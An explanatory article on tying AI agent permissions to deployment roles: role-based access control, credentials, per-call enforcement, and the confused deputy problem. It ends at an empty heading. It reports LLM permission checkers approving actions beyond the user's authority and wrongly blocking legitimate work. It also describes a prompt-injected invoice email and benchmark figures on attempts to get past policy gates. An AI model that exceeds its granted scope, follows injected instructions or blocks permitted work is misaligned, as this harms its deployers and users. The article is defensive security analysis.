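# Scoping AI permissions by deployment role rather than by underlying model

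## What a permission can be attached to when one model does many jobs

Access control governs who may do what to which data and services. For most of its history, "who" meant a person at a terminal or a program that a person had started. Organisations now also let AI agents into their mailboxes, ledgers and payment systems. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling other software. If an organisation attaches permissions to the model, every agent that runs on it has the same rights. Scoping permissions by deployment role ties them to the job instead, so an agent that handles mail gets the rights of a mail clerk and one that pays invoices gets those of a bookkeeper, even though both run on the same model.

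### One set of weights, many agents

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers set by training. The weights stay the same until somebody retrains the model, and any number of computers can hold a copy. An instance is one running copy, with its own context, tools and credentials. The context is the text the instance works from at a given moment, such as instructions, documents and the results of earlier steps. It usually opens with a system prompt, in which whoever deploys the model describes the job. Tools are outside functions that the instance can call, such as a mail search or a bank transfer. Credentials are the keys or tokens that make other systems accept those calls.

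*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model with two layers of software around it. The harness turns the model's output into actions and turns the outcomes back into input. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services, and sometimes to a memory. Together they run a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and starts again. The model itself only produces output. To pay an invoice, it writes a structured request naming the tool, amount and payee, and the surrounding software sends that request to the bank with a credential the deploying firm supplied. The same weights do a different job when they are given a different system prompt, tools and credential.

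From here on, the example is an invented firm that rents one model and runs it in three roles. A role is a named job with a set of permissions that stays the same whichever model or instance fills it.

| Role | May read | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox assistant | Incoming mail, address book | Save draft replies for a person to send | Send mail, open the accounts |
| Bookkeeper | Invoices, supplier list, ledger | Pay listed suppliers up to €2,000 per invoice, propose larger payments | Approve a proposed payment, read the inbox |
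| Reviewer | Proposed payments and the invoices behind them | Approve or reject a proposed payment | Create or alter a payment |

Each role might have one instance on a quiet day, but ten bookkeepers may run side by side at the end of the month. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of the model as a trained artefact, the identity of each configured deployment, with its prompt and tool grants, and the identity of each running process. The authority that a person or organisation has delegated is a further layer. The firm therefore has one model identity, three agent identities, one for each configured deployment, and as many process identities as it has running instances. The paper locates most of the weaknesses at the level of the configured deployment, because an attacker can plant text in a prompt, steal a credential or abuse a tool without changing the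 model.

### Principals and least privilege

Much of the permissions vocabulary is fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) used "principal" for the entity that receives authorisations and is accountable for what happens under them. The term now means any person, organisation or agent whose authority others can represent, limit and audit.

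One person can act as more than one principal. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined a user who is responsible for valuable information but sometimes wants to use the computer for something unrelated. To prevent accidents, the user signs in for that other work as a different principal, one without access to the valuable files. A firm can likewise set up three principals that use the same model weights, each with its own rights.

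The reason to scope permissions by deployment role is least privilege, the rule that a principal gets only the permissions its current task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this rule to programs as well as users. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves auditors with fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

A request must pass two checks before it takes effect, and people often confuse them. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation determines whether that party may do this particular thing. When a bookkeeper instance asks to pay €1,800, the payment system authenticates it by verifying that the credential belongs to the bookkeeper's account, then authorises the payment if the payee and amount are within what a bookkeeper may pay. A request for €18,000 would pass authentication but fail authorisation because the amount is too large.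 Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) add in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an AI model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, which code outside the model must approve or reject.

For the same reason, having a tool in its list doesn't entitle an agent to use it in every possible way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a permission, which covers one specific operation or access, from authority, which is all the resources a principal may reach and effects it may produce. The bookkeeper's payment tool can technically send any sum to any account, but the role's permission covers only payments of up to €2,000 to listed suppliers.

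Other systems can apply such a permission only if they can tell which role an instance holds. They identify the role from an account or credential called the role identity. Surapani and colleagues propose that the record behind it specify the instance, the operator, the person or process that authorised it, the tools available, the scope and duration of the authority, and the evidence needed to reconstruct its actions later. No standard yet prescribes all of this. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and asked the public what was missing.

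### Roles and capabilities

Role-based access control originated in offices, banks and hospitals. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), both at NIST, argued that commercial firms and civilian agencies relied too heavily on discretionary access control, in which users who control a file decide who else may use it. In a hospital, the institution owns the records, and its rules should determine who sees and changes them. Ferraiolo and Kuhn attached permissions to job functions. For example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but cannot pass that right on to a nurse.

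Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave the idea a compact mathematical form. It has users, roles, permissions and sessions, and two relations connect the first three:

- User assignment, UA, is a set of pairs (u, r), each recording that user u belongs to role r.
- Permission assignment, PA, is a set of pairs (p, r), each recording that role r carries permission p.

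Users get permissions only through roles. A session belongs to exactly one user, who activates some or all of their roles in it. Its rights are the union of what those active roles carry:

permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r in roles(s) }

The division is useful because the two relations change at different speeds. People often join, leave and move between departments, while a bookkeeper's duties stay much the same from year to year. For the firm with one model, the table above is the permission assignment. Starting a tenth bookkeeper instance, or moving the bookkeeping to another company's model, changes only which instances hold the role.

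The main alternative is the capability, an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves that the bearer may use it. Saltzer and Schroeder contrasted a guard who holds a list of authorised names with a lock that opens to anyone who has the key. A capability works like the key. The firm could give a bookkeeper instance a capability for one payment of €640 to one supplier, and the payment system would accept it without looking up any role. Capabilities are fast to check and easy to limit to narrow uses, but they weaken accountability because the system that checks them has no record of how the bearer got them.

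Most real systems combine lists and tickets, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed of the machines of their day. A guard with a list checks who the user is and issues temporary tickets, which the lower levels of the system accept. The same division suits agents. The firm can keep roles in a list that its staff can review, and issue each instance a short-lived ticket when it starts work.

### Four possible bearers

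Suppose the firm attaches rights to the model, with a rule such as "this model may touch payments". The model then needs every right that any of the three jobs requires. Because the rule doesn't distinguish between instances, each one holds all the rights in the table's three rows.

Now a stranger emails an invoice for €40,000 with a line ordering immediate payment. The inbox instance reads the message because reading mail is its job. If permissions are attached to the model and the instance obeys the line, it can propose the payment with the bookkeeper's rights and approve it with the reviewer's. Under role permissions, the same mistake produces a strange draft reply, which a person sees before anything is sent.

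Restricting the model's permissions doesn't solve the problem, because if the firm takes away the model's access to payments, the bookkeeper can't do its job. Each new role makes the problem worse. If the firm added a fourth job that needs personnel files, the instance that reads mail from strangers would also get access to those files.

A model's name is also too general to attach a permission to. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same weights have the same model-level identity, even when they behave differently. The provider that rents the firm its model also rents it to other customers, so a bank that accepted payment orders from "this model" would have no basis for refusing orders from their deployments.

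Saltzer and Schroeder worked through a close parallel, in which several programs share one copy of a mathematical routine in memory. Each program has its own protected settings that fix which parts of memory it can reach, and those settings stay in force while the routine runs on that program's behalf. The routine therefore has essentially no access beyond the caller's. One set of model weights can likewise serve many roles, each with its own permissions. There are still reasons to restrict a model as a whole, chiefly that some of its abilities are present in every job, but those reasons concern what the model can do and don't help separate the firm's payments work from its post.

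The second candidate is the human user. The agent inherits the rights of whoever gave it the task, so it can never do more than that person could, and the logs identify someone who can answer for the result. But people hold far more rights than any one task requires. If the finance director asks for help with the morning's mail, an agent that inherits the director's rights can also move the company's money.

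Whose permissions an agent uses can depend on where it runs. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, an agent running inside ChatGPT can use the connections of the person it is working for, if the connected application supports this. In Slack, the same kind of agent generally uses a shared connection, or one that belongs to the agent or its builder, because Slack cannot pause the run to authenticate each person who calls on it. Colleagues with different access rights then reach company data through the same fixed set of rights.

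Many organisations have not decided what a permission should attach to. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 per cent treat agents as separate principals. Another 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys, and the rest let agents use credentials that belong to people. With a shared key, a log shows that someone holding the key made a payment, but not whether it was the bookkeeper, the reviewer or an employee with a script.

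Attaching permissions to a role avoids both the union of rights and the director's surplus, but numerical limits need care. Wei and Xiong (2026) note in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that limits on individual agents do not enforce the same limit on the whole task, since two agents that may each make one purchase can make two between them. If the firm wants to cap the day's payments at €10,000, it has to attach the cap to the role and count payments across all ten bookkeepers. Giving each instance its own €10,000 cap would allow €100,000 in total.

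Even then, a role's permissions are always in force, so the bookkeeper may pay any listed supplier even when nobody has asked it to. The last option is to attach permissions to a single task. Zhou and Zhang define a task grant as a part of the user's authority that passes to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. Wei and Xiong go further and would write every grant as a set of permitted effects: which records the agent may read, to whom it may disclose them, what it may change and how much it may spend. "Pay invoice 4417, €640, once, by Friday" is a grant of this kind, and it leaves a confused or hijacked instance very little to misuse.

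Such a grant is hard to write because, as Zhou and Zhang stress, users usually state a goal and the agent finds out what it needs along the way. The bookkeeper might discover that invoice 4417 has a credit note against it, in a folder the grant doesn't cover. A grant narrow enough to be safe can therefore block legitimate work, but broadening it to allow for surprises makes it more like a permission for a whole role. Wei and Xiong offer proofs about their scheme under stated assumptions, but have not yet measured how it performs in deployment.

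These options combine well, apart from the model. Where an agent acts for a person, the firm can allow only what the role, the person and the task all permit:

effective permissions = role ∩ user ∩ task

The finance director may be entitled to pay €100,000, but the bookkeeper role is limited to €2,000 and the task to €640, so the instance can pay no more than €640. In its enterprise guidance, OpenAI likewise asks deployers to distinguish the responsible user or organisation from the agent, the runtime and the task.

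One production system already applies part of this. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) sets out an access matrix with separate rows for human operators, AI agents and automated workflows. Agents act on behalf of a user and can read the core platform but never write to it, while human operators can write to it after their rights are temporarily raised. Agents have no direct access to devices, and humans have it only in emergencies. An operator who could change the core platform directly therefore cannot do so through an agent. The matrix shows that a firm can base permissions on the kind of actor as well as the user's own rights, regardless of which model the agent runs on.

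### What role-based access control assumes about people

Besides limiting damage, roles can enforce separation of duties, the rule that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive action. Sandhu and colleagues describe mutually exclusive roles, such as purchasing manager and accounts payable manager, which no one person may hold at the same time because the combination would make fraud easy. The firm's bookkeeper and reviewer roles are mutually exclusive in the same way.

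The rule works because the people in the two roles are different minds. A dishonest bookkeeper has to find a reviewer willing to join in, and a careless bookkeeper's error gets through only if the reviewer misses it too. Sandhu and colleagues wrote this premise into their model: "A user in this model is a human being." They said the notion could be extended to robots or networks of computers, but left that out for simplicity. They also warned that separation breaks down if one individual holds two user identifiers.

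When one model fills several roles, no definition of "user" fits well. If the model is the user and each instance is one of its sessions, the formalism applies neatly, because a user may have several sessions open at once with different roles active in each. But the rule of mutual exclusion then forbids the firm to assign the model both the bookkeeper and reviewer roles. Ferraiolo and Kuhn discussed a more flexible rule, under which one person may hold both roles but may not authorise a payment that they initiated. Under that rule, the reviewer could never approve any payment the bookkeeper proposed, because the same model would have initiated it.

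The firm can instead register each role account as a separate user. The software then processes the accounts as three users in three roles and reports no conflict, because it cannot detect that they use the same weights. This is similar to one person having several identifiers.

Two instances of one model resemble one person with two accounts, but for containing theft and accidents they are separate parties. A person carries the same memory and intentions from one account to the other. But the instances have separate contexts, so the reviewer has not read the email that misled the inbox assistant unless somebody copies its text into a proposed payment. They also have separate credentials, so a thief who steals the bookkeeper's cannot use them to approve payments.

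The instances share everything that training put into the weights, including the errors they tend to make. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended giving two keys to different people so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust would be enough to compromise the protected information. They also advised designers to minimise any mechanism that all users depend on, and every role in the firm depends on the same weights. A forged invoice that fools the bookkeeper may fool the reviewer for the same reason, even when both accounts' permissions are set correctly. The firm would have to measure how often this happens, because the role assignments don't show it.

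## Issuing a role identity and checking each action against it

A table of roles has no effect until other systems can identify who holds a role and code compares each action with the table. For example, on Wednesday the office manager, who may order payments of up to €1,000, asks a bookkeeper instance to pay invoice 4417, €640 to a listed supplier, by Friday. The firm has already registered an identity for the bookkeeper role. The instance obtains a short-lived credential under that identity, the model proposes the payment, and an enforcement point (code outside the model that decides on each action before it takes effect) allows or refuses it.

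### Registering the role

The firm first creates an entry for the agent in its directory, the system that already holds employee accounts. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends that each agent have its own identity there, with a named human owner and a written purpose. It warns against sharing one secret among several agents. Surapani and colleagues would also record which model and memory the agent uses, whether it may start other agents, and the threshold above which a person must approve its actions.

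The entry outlasts any instance. Surapani and colleagues give it four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. If somebody steals a bookkeeper's credential, the firm can suspend the identity but keep the entry, so auditors can still see who was responsible for earlier payments. Suspension helps only if it also cancels credentials already in use, and Microsoft advises organisations to rehearse this.

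Microsoft's directory service has a separate type of account for agents, called Entra Agent ID. An administrator can grant permissions once to a blueprint, and every agent identity made from that blueprint inherits them. Ten bookkeeping agents could therefore share the same permissions but appear under separate names in the log. When an agent works for a particular person, it can use delegated permissions, which never exceed that person's access.

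Microsoft denies agents some rights altogether. An agent identity can't hold the roles of Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator, or any role that a customer has defined. Microsoft also blocks some permissions in Graph, the interface through which programs reach its services. For example, an agent may receive permission to read every user's profile but not to change those profiles, even if an administrator consents. Microsoft reasons that many such powers "assume a human administrator with careful intent".

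The ban covers every agent identity, whatever model runs behind it, but agents may still hold the Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator roles, which give control over an organisation's mail and document storage. The firm itself would have to keep its inbox assistant out of the Exchange Administrator role.

### A credential for one run

A newly started instance has to prove that it holds the role, but it doesn't yet have the credential it needs to do so safely. Surapani and colleagues address this by separating identity from authority, which a single password usually combines. One credential identifies the running software. The software receives authority to act after a check of the user, the policy and the agent's proposed call.

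One way to identify the software is with SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open specification for giving cryptographic identities to workloads (running pieces of software). A companion program, SPIRE, checks where and how a process is running before issuing it an identity. The bookkeeper's harness gets a short-lived document that names it as a bookkeeper, and nobody has to paste a password into a settings file.

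The authority to act usually comes through OAuth, the standard used when a website asks to see someone's calendar. An authorisation server issues a token listing what its holder may do, and the service that receives the token checks it before acting. The usual entries, called scopes, are coarse. A scope for sending email doesn't specify the recipient or the content. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token describe a single transaction, so the bookkeeper's token could name the supplier, the invoice and the €640. The payment system would have to understand those fields, but Surapani and colleagues found no agreed vocabulary for them.

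The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common convention for connecting agents to tools, also uses OAuth. Under its July 2026 revision, an agent can start with a narrow scope and request a wider one when a service rejects a call because the scope is too narrow.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, spreads the limits over several identities. AWS's *Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* separates the agent's directory entry from the service identity it runs as, the transaction identity of a single call, and the identity of the user it works for. Broad limits belong on the service identity, so the bookkeeper could never reach personnel files, whatever a particular task allowed. The €640 limit for invoice 4417 belongs on the transaction identity. The token carries the office manager's own limits, and the service that holds the data applies them. AWS recommends credentials that expire after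 15 to 60 minutes, so a stolen copy would work for an hour at most.

This only works if the agent has its own account instead of using the office manager's. AWS's *Separate agent and human user permission* recommends distinct identities so that audit logs show whether a person or an agent acted, and so that a misconfigured agent cannot take on a role meant for people. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* also distinguishes acting on behalf of someone from acting as them. OpenFGA, an authorisation system, stores a relation that records whom an agent may act for, and the firm can remove that relation without changing the person's own access.

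### What a valid credential proves

A SPIFFE identity identifies the workload calling the payment system, but not the weights that produced the request. Because the firm rents its model, the weights run on the provider's computers, while the credential belongs to the harness on the firm's own. If the harness sent its prompts to another model, the payment system would still receive the same bookkeeper identity. That suits a permission tied to a job, but the credential is not evidence that the model reasons well.

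A digital signature proves that the holder of a key signed an action. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof that a person understood and intended the action. That second kind of proof remains an open problem, because the model's reasoning comes between the office manager's request and the payment and leaves no cryptographic record.

Often the record doesn't identify the person an agent was acting for. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a platform for running agents, Surapani and colleagues found that every call passes an access check and can be traced to the agent's service role, but not to that person. They also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

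### Old mistakes with new software

NIST opened its agent identity project with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. They asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task, and how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The project covers agents inside organisations but not those that arrive from untrusted sources. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with a working example built from commercial products. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has released a summary of the comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), and now takes feedback on a rolling basis.

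NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) draws on those comments to describe what goes wrong in practice, and almost all of these problems are decades old. People give agents their own passwords, so nobody can tell who made a transaction. Developers give agents long-lived keys because that is the quickest way to get a prototype working. The keys then sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, and anyone who finds one can use it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession limits this damage by tying a token to a private key, so a thief needs both.

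Broad scopes persist even in organisations that have moved to modern systems. NIST expects agents to make them more dangerous, because an agent with a loosely worded goal tries several ways to reach it and may use data or tools nobody anticipated. Many people also run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. Such an agent can do whatever its user can, and other systems can't distinguish it from the user.

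In the firm, the worst case would be a bookkeeper with the finance director's password in a text file. The role table would still list the bookkeeper's limit as €2,000, but the bank would apply the director's limit of €100,000.

### Five layers and a decision at every call

Once the harness has its credential, the model can propose the payment. Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties to such a call in five layers, which they call the principal hierarchy. In the firm these would be:

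- Layer 0, the human user: the office manager, whose request starts the work.
- Layer 1, the operator: the firm, which chooses the model and tools and sets the role's limits.
- Layer 2, the orchestrator: the bookkeeper instance, which turns the request into steps.
- Layer 3, sub-agents: any helper that the bookkeeper starts, for instance to search the ledger for an earlier payment.
- Layer 4, tool endpoints: the ledger, the invoice store and the payment system.

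Authority should narrow as it passes down the layers, but this is hard to guarantee once agents hand tokens to one another. Information also travels up the layers. The text of invoice 4417, for example, comes from layer 4 and was written by an outsider. The bookkeeper needs authority to read the invoice store, but the text there carries no authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep one record of who gave authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from, and they want the enforcement point to consult both.

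They also argue that the system should decide permission at each tool call rather than once at the start of the job. When the office manager makes the request, nobody knows which calls the model will make, so approving the payment tool in advance means approving every payment it can make. A call that was proper at the start may also become improper while the token remains valid, because the office manager may cancel the request or the firm may remove the supplier from its list. Checking the log afterwards is too late for a payment that nobody can reverse. Saltzer and Schroeder called for this kind of checking in 1975 under the name "complete mediation", the rule that a system checks every access to every object.

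Surapani and colleagues accept that training the model to respect the hierarchy reduces the number of bad proposals, and they would use it as a first filter. They don't accept it as the deciding check, because a trained model complies only with some probability and leaves no record of a policy decision.

To decide, the enforcement point needs seven things, which Surapani and colleagues list as the elements of a tool invocation:

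| Element | In the bookkeeper's payment |
|---|---|
| Chain of principals | Office manager, firm, bookkeeper instance |
| Operation | Make a payment |
| Target | Payment system |
| Arguments | Supplier, €640, invoice 4417 |
| Delegated scope | Pay this invoice once, by Friday |
| Time and session | Wednesday morning, credential still valid, invoice unpaid |
| Provenance | The office manager's request, and the invoice that supplied the amount |

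The model supplies the operation, target and arguments. Everything else used in the check should come from the credential, the token and the firm's own records. If the enforcement point took the requester's name from the model's output, it would only be checking the model against itself. On one route of the system in *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), before sending a call, the software checks the authenticated caller, the permitted tool, the scope of the task, and whether the task is still assigned to that agent.

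### The intersection rule

With those facts, the enforcement point can apply the intersection rule from the previous section and allow only actions that the role, the requester and the task all permit. Each of these three terms is a set of fully specified actions, so adding a term can narrow the result but never widen it.

Here the role's limit is €2,000 per invoice, the office manager's is €1,000, and the task covers one payment of €640 to one supplier. Four proposals show what each term contributes:

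| Proposed call | Role | Requester | Task | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €640 to the supplier of invoice 4417 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| €640 to another listed supplier | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| €1,500 for a second invoice that the office manager asked it to pay | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| €6,400 for invoice 4417, after a misread decimal point | No | No | No | Refuse |

A system that checked only the role would make the two middle payments.

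Versions of the rule differ in which sets of permissions they intersect. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) demonstrates a version with two sets, the user's permissions and the agent's. ATH Protocol's *scope intersection* adds a third, the permissions the agent requests for the current task. This third set limits what an uncompromised agent can do by mistake, but an agent under an attacker's control can request everything, leaving only the other two sets to restrict it. A task limit that the firm sets outside the agent restricts it in both cases.

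An intersection of permissions also doesn't track how often each permission has been used. If the bookkeeper proposes the same €640 payment twice, both proposals fit the task description unless something has recorded the first. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, handles this with separate usage counters for the user's permissions and for a ceiling set by the application. If the user permits two messages and the application permits one, the monitor rejects the second. A message that lists the same recipient twice counts as two uses. As with a daily cap on payments, the firm's bookkeepers would have to share one counter.

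Some agents start on a schedule or in response to an event, with no requester. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes them from agents that act for a user. For a month-end payment run, the firm could calculate the agent's permissions from the role and task alone. Or it could name the employee who set up the schedule as the requester, so that the employee's limits still apply and their name appears in the log.

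A payment can also satisfy all three terms and still serve a stranger's purpose, as when a forged invoice prompts the office manager's request.

### Where to put the check, and what to write down

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point and find the same trade-off throughout. Code close to the model has information about the task but the least control over what happens. A guard inside the bookkeeper's harness has access to the office manager's request for invoice 4417, but it can't stop a call that reaches the payment system by another route. The payment system can stop any payment, but it may receive only a valid credential and an amount. The researchers conclude that a deployment needs checks in several places. Microsoft likewise says services should re-check role and scope on every call, even if an earlier component reports having done so.

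After the decision, the enforcement point writes a log entry. The fields Microsoft lists include the agent's identity, the role it used, the effective scope, the resource and action, the user it acted for, the time, and an identifier that links the entry to related entries in other systems. A log of only the model's replies isn't enough for an investigation, because it doesn't show which calls ran or under what authority.

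Logs can also lose entries when several processes write to them at once. In a test reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), 9.66 per cent of the records were lost with two writers and 31.32 per cent with eight. Locking the file prevented the loss but made each write take about four and a half times as long. Ten bookkeepers writing to the same log at the end of the month would need such a lock.

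### How much a check outside the model prevents

Those figures come from a wider experiment that measured how much protection an enforcement point gives. Jing placed four components between an agent and a computer's operating system. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate approves or rejects it, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval applies to the exact content that will run and works only once. Jing assumes the attacker is the agent itself or someone who has taken control of it.

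The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the gate, 31 attacks on the approvals, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Jing ran them against eight variants, from no protection to the full deployed system. The attack rates below cover the 117 bypass attempts that could run.

| Configuration | Bypass attempts that succeeded | Normal tasks denied |
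|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that examines the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a check that approved files have not changed | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Another variant accepted only structured requests, with a named operation and typed arguments, much like the bookkeeper's tool calls. It let through 22.2 per cent of the attacks that could take that form, but there were only 18 of them. The check for changed files made no difference to bypass attempts because it guards against attacks on approved content, where it raised the share blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent.

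The last drop, from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent, came from the sandbox, an operating system feature that limits which files and processes a program can touch. It stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else. When Jing ran 88 of the attacks for real, with the sandbox on and then off, 45 succeeded only with it off, and none succeeded only with it on. The firm could not count on the same gain for its payments, because a sandbox can keep a program away from files but, as Surapani and colleagues point out, cannot check whether the user authorised an application's action.

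Jing calculated the 7.7 per cent by modelling how the sandbox would behave across the full benchmark. In a subset run on the real system, 5 of 66 attacks took effect, or 7.6 per cent. The two rates almost match, but none of those five attacks had been predicted to succeed, so the overall rate is more trustworthy than the forecast for any particular attack. All the tests ran on one Windows machine, and Jing did not study agents that conspire with each other.

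For comparison, Jing tested Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra without an enforcement point. Jing instructed each model to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had it judge 150 cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations and 94.7 per cent of the bypass attempts. At the setting meant to make answers most repeatable, all five answers agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

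Jing's headline figures, including the 78.1 per cent, count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request. A model that followed the instruction and asked for approval is therefore scored as having let the operation through. The models would have done better if an attentive person had answered their requests. The gate's figures use the same convention, but the models faced a smaller sample of cases, so the gap between 94.7 and 7.7 per cent is only a rough guide to the difference.

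For role permissions, the gate's most important property is that it makes the same decision for a given action and policy, whichever model proposed the action. A firm can therefore change models without rewriting the bookkeeper's limits. Jing has not yet tested this by running agents on different models through the whole system. The gate also makes no model calls, whereas the prompted models cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

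### The cost in blocked work

The deployed system denied 6 of the 54 normal tasks, which is the 11.1 per cent in the table. An initial count of 11 included five read-only operations that Jing's model of the sandbox wrongly classified as writes. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 5 and 22 per cent.

The gate refused no legitimate task. The denials arose because the gate and the sandbox had different lists. For example, the gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox kept closed. Similarly, if the firm added a supplier to the bookkeeper's list but not to the bank's, the enforcement point would approve the payment and the bank would reject it. Jing's remedy is to keep the two lists aligned, which does not weaken security.

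Other refusals are harder to avoid, because a fixed rule can't anticipate every legitimate request. The usual solution is to ask a person to approve the action. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests soon learn to click "allow" without reading them, just as some users approve a login they never attempted after an attacker sends them dozens of prompts. Surapani and colleagues would ask for approval only for actions with serious consequences, and would show the person the exact operation, its arguments and the sources that led to it.

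Several coding agents now pass these approvals to a second model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The checkers approved 54 to 93 per cent of the actions that went beyond the user's authority and blocked 10 to 37 per cent of those within it. Statistically, they were no more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one.

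Stronger models didn't solve the problem. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24 with a stronger checker, but only because that model refused to give a verdict in the second stage of checking, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The checkers missed unauthorised actions mainly because they had not been told the permitted scope of the task. Of 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. For instance, a user had asked for old files to be deleted without saying that only their own were meant. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the permitted scope, the share of these actions that the checkers missed fell from 67 to 92 per cent to 8 to 26 per cent. Wrongful blocks also fell, to 2 or 3 per cent, whereas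 making the checker stricter had reduced misses but increased wrongful blocks.

Some errors remained even then. Codex's checker rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. It approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly because it judged that little could go wrong. An enforcement point that applied the intersection rule would have refused them, since low risk doesn't put an action inside the task.

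Yang and colleagues took their scope sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct. The firm would have to get its scope sentences from the office manager, who is more likely to write an incomplete one, such as "please pay the outstanding invoices".

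## The confused deputy problem in AI agents

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses authority it holds for one party on behalf of another. The original example was a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output.

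The staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX, and gave it a licence to write to any file in its home directory. That directory also held Tymshare's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the request, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

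Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them all. Barring the compiler from writing in other people's directories would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output there. Barring it from writing in SYSX would have blocked users with legitimate access. A ban on writing to BILL would have protected only that file, and somebody would have had to extend the ban whenever Tymshare added another sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but became unsafe when the staff later granted the licence for an unrelated purpose.

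Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources. It was meant to use its licence to write statistics and the customer's rights to write debugging output. But it requested every file by name, and a name doesn't indicate which authority the request relies on. Hardy wrote, "The compiler had no way of expressing these intents!" The operating system therefore allowed any request that either authority permitted.

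Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or choose which authority to use before opening a file. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would then fail. However, some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the company also had to control access to things other than files.

### When the requester has too few rights

An AI agent can be in the same position as the compiler. It has credentials from the firm that deployed it and takes requests from people with their own rights. Surapani and colleagues see three differences: the agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, the authority is spread over several people and systems, and a hostile request may arrive inside a document instead of as an explicit call. Reid and colleagues add that developers generally don't train models to question a requester's authority.

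Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition formally. Let R be the set of pairs (a, b) in which a has permission to access b. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for an authenticated user and

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R

In one example, an employee asks an agent to "show me all employee salaries". The employee does not have permission to open the personnel database, but the agent does because it performs administrative tasks there. If the agent runs the query, the employee gets data they could not have accessed directly.

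The intersection rule stops this because the agent may do only what the requester could also do. In the firm, a salesperson who can't open the ledger would get nothing from it by asking the bookkeeper.

The rule can block access that a program needs to do its job. In Hardy's case, if Tymshare had limited the compiler to its customers' rights, BILL would have been safe, but the compiler could no longer have written to STAT. Some agents likewise need rights that their users lack. The firm may want the bookkeeper to check a supplier's bank details for an office manager who isn't allowed to see them. For that step, the firm has to set the bookkeeper's permissions without regard to the requester's rights, and then ensure that nobody can redirect the step to another purpose.

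### The Instagram account takeovers

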